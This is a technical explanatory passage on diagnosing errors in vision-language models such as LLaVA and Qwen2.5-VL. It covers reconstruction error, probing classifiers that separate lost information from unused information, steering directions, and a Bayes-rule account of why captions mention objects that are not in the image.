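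Comparisons within one system are more informative. One dataset of photographs taken by blind people marks the region that contains the answer to each question. LLaVA was less accurate when the reconstruction error was high in that region, but not when it was high elsewhere. When asked for the fifth number in one picture, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8", and patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest error. This is consistent with the projector losing the digit, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because small or blurred writing could be hard both to reconstruct and to read. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship between reconstruction error and accuracy.

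### Missing information and unused information

To find where an answer goes wrong, one can train small classifiers to answer the same question from different parts of the system. For a picture of apples, one classifier might try to count them from the encoder's output and another from the projector's.

| From the encoder's output | From the projector's output | Model's answer | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
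| Fails | Fails | Wrong | The encoder didn't record the number |
| Succeeds | Fails | Wrong | The projector lost it |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Wrong | The language model didn't use it |

The classifiers need a control for guessing, since most bowls may contain similar numbers of apples. A nonlinear classifier may also find information that the frozen layers can't read, like the colours in the earlier example of encoder B. Further training of the projector could then put that information into a form the layers can read, without changing the language model.

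In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma et al. (2024) adapted models to new kinds of images on four datasets. Training only the projector improved the models' performance, but the projector's output didn't contain more information about the visual attributes that mattered in the new domain. A projector can only keep, discard or rearrange what the encoder supplies, so the training probably helped by putting existing information in a form that the language model could use better.

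Changing a model's internal vectors could also help separate the two problems. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) describes how researchers working on text had found a single direction in the residual stream that controls how much a model relies on its context. The paper investigates whether a similar control exists for images. If adjusting it turned a wrong answer about a picture into a right one, the language model probably had the information but wasn't using it. This can happen when a model recognizes an object too late to recall facts about it.

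### Invented objects in captions

A caption that mentions something absent from the picture can result from either problem. The language model always has expectations based on the preceding words, and the visual tokens have to provide enough evidence to overrule them. For an ideal predictor, Bayes' rule gives the balance between two possible words, "bonfire" (B) and "sandcastle" (S):

P(B | image, text) / P(S | image, text) = [P(image | B, text) / P(image | S, text)] × [P(B | text) / P(S | text)]

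Suppose a photograph shows a bonfire and the caption so far is "friends on a beach building a". From the text alone, "sandcastle" might be 20 times as probable as "bonfire". If the image raises the odds of "bonfire" over "sandcastle" by a factor of 50, "bonfire" becomes 2.5 times as probable. If it raises them only by a factor of 2, "sandcastle" remains 10 times as probable, and the model will probably write about an object that isn't there.

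The evidence could be weak because the projector lost information about the flames or because the language model gave it too little weight. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) describe the second possibility in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, saying that image-and-text models often rely on patterns memorised from text and make too little use of the image. Replacing the photograph with a black image would show how strongly the text alone favours "sandcastle". One would still need to test the projector's output to find out whether information about the flames had reached the language model.

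The *Vision-Flan* experiments suggest that a frozen language model doesn't have to make many such errors. Training only the projector in the second stage brought the score on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, close to that of the fully trained model. Some of this gain may come from learning when to answer "no". Writing a long caption is also a different test, because the model chooses which objects to mention. Once it has written "sandcastle", that word becomes part of the text that shapes the rest of the caption, and the model may then add related details such as children with buckets.
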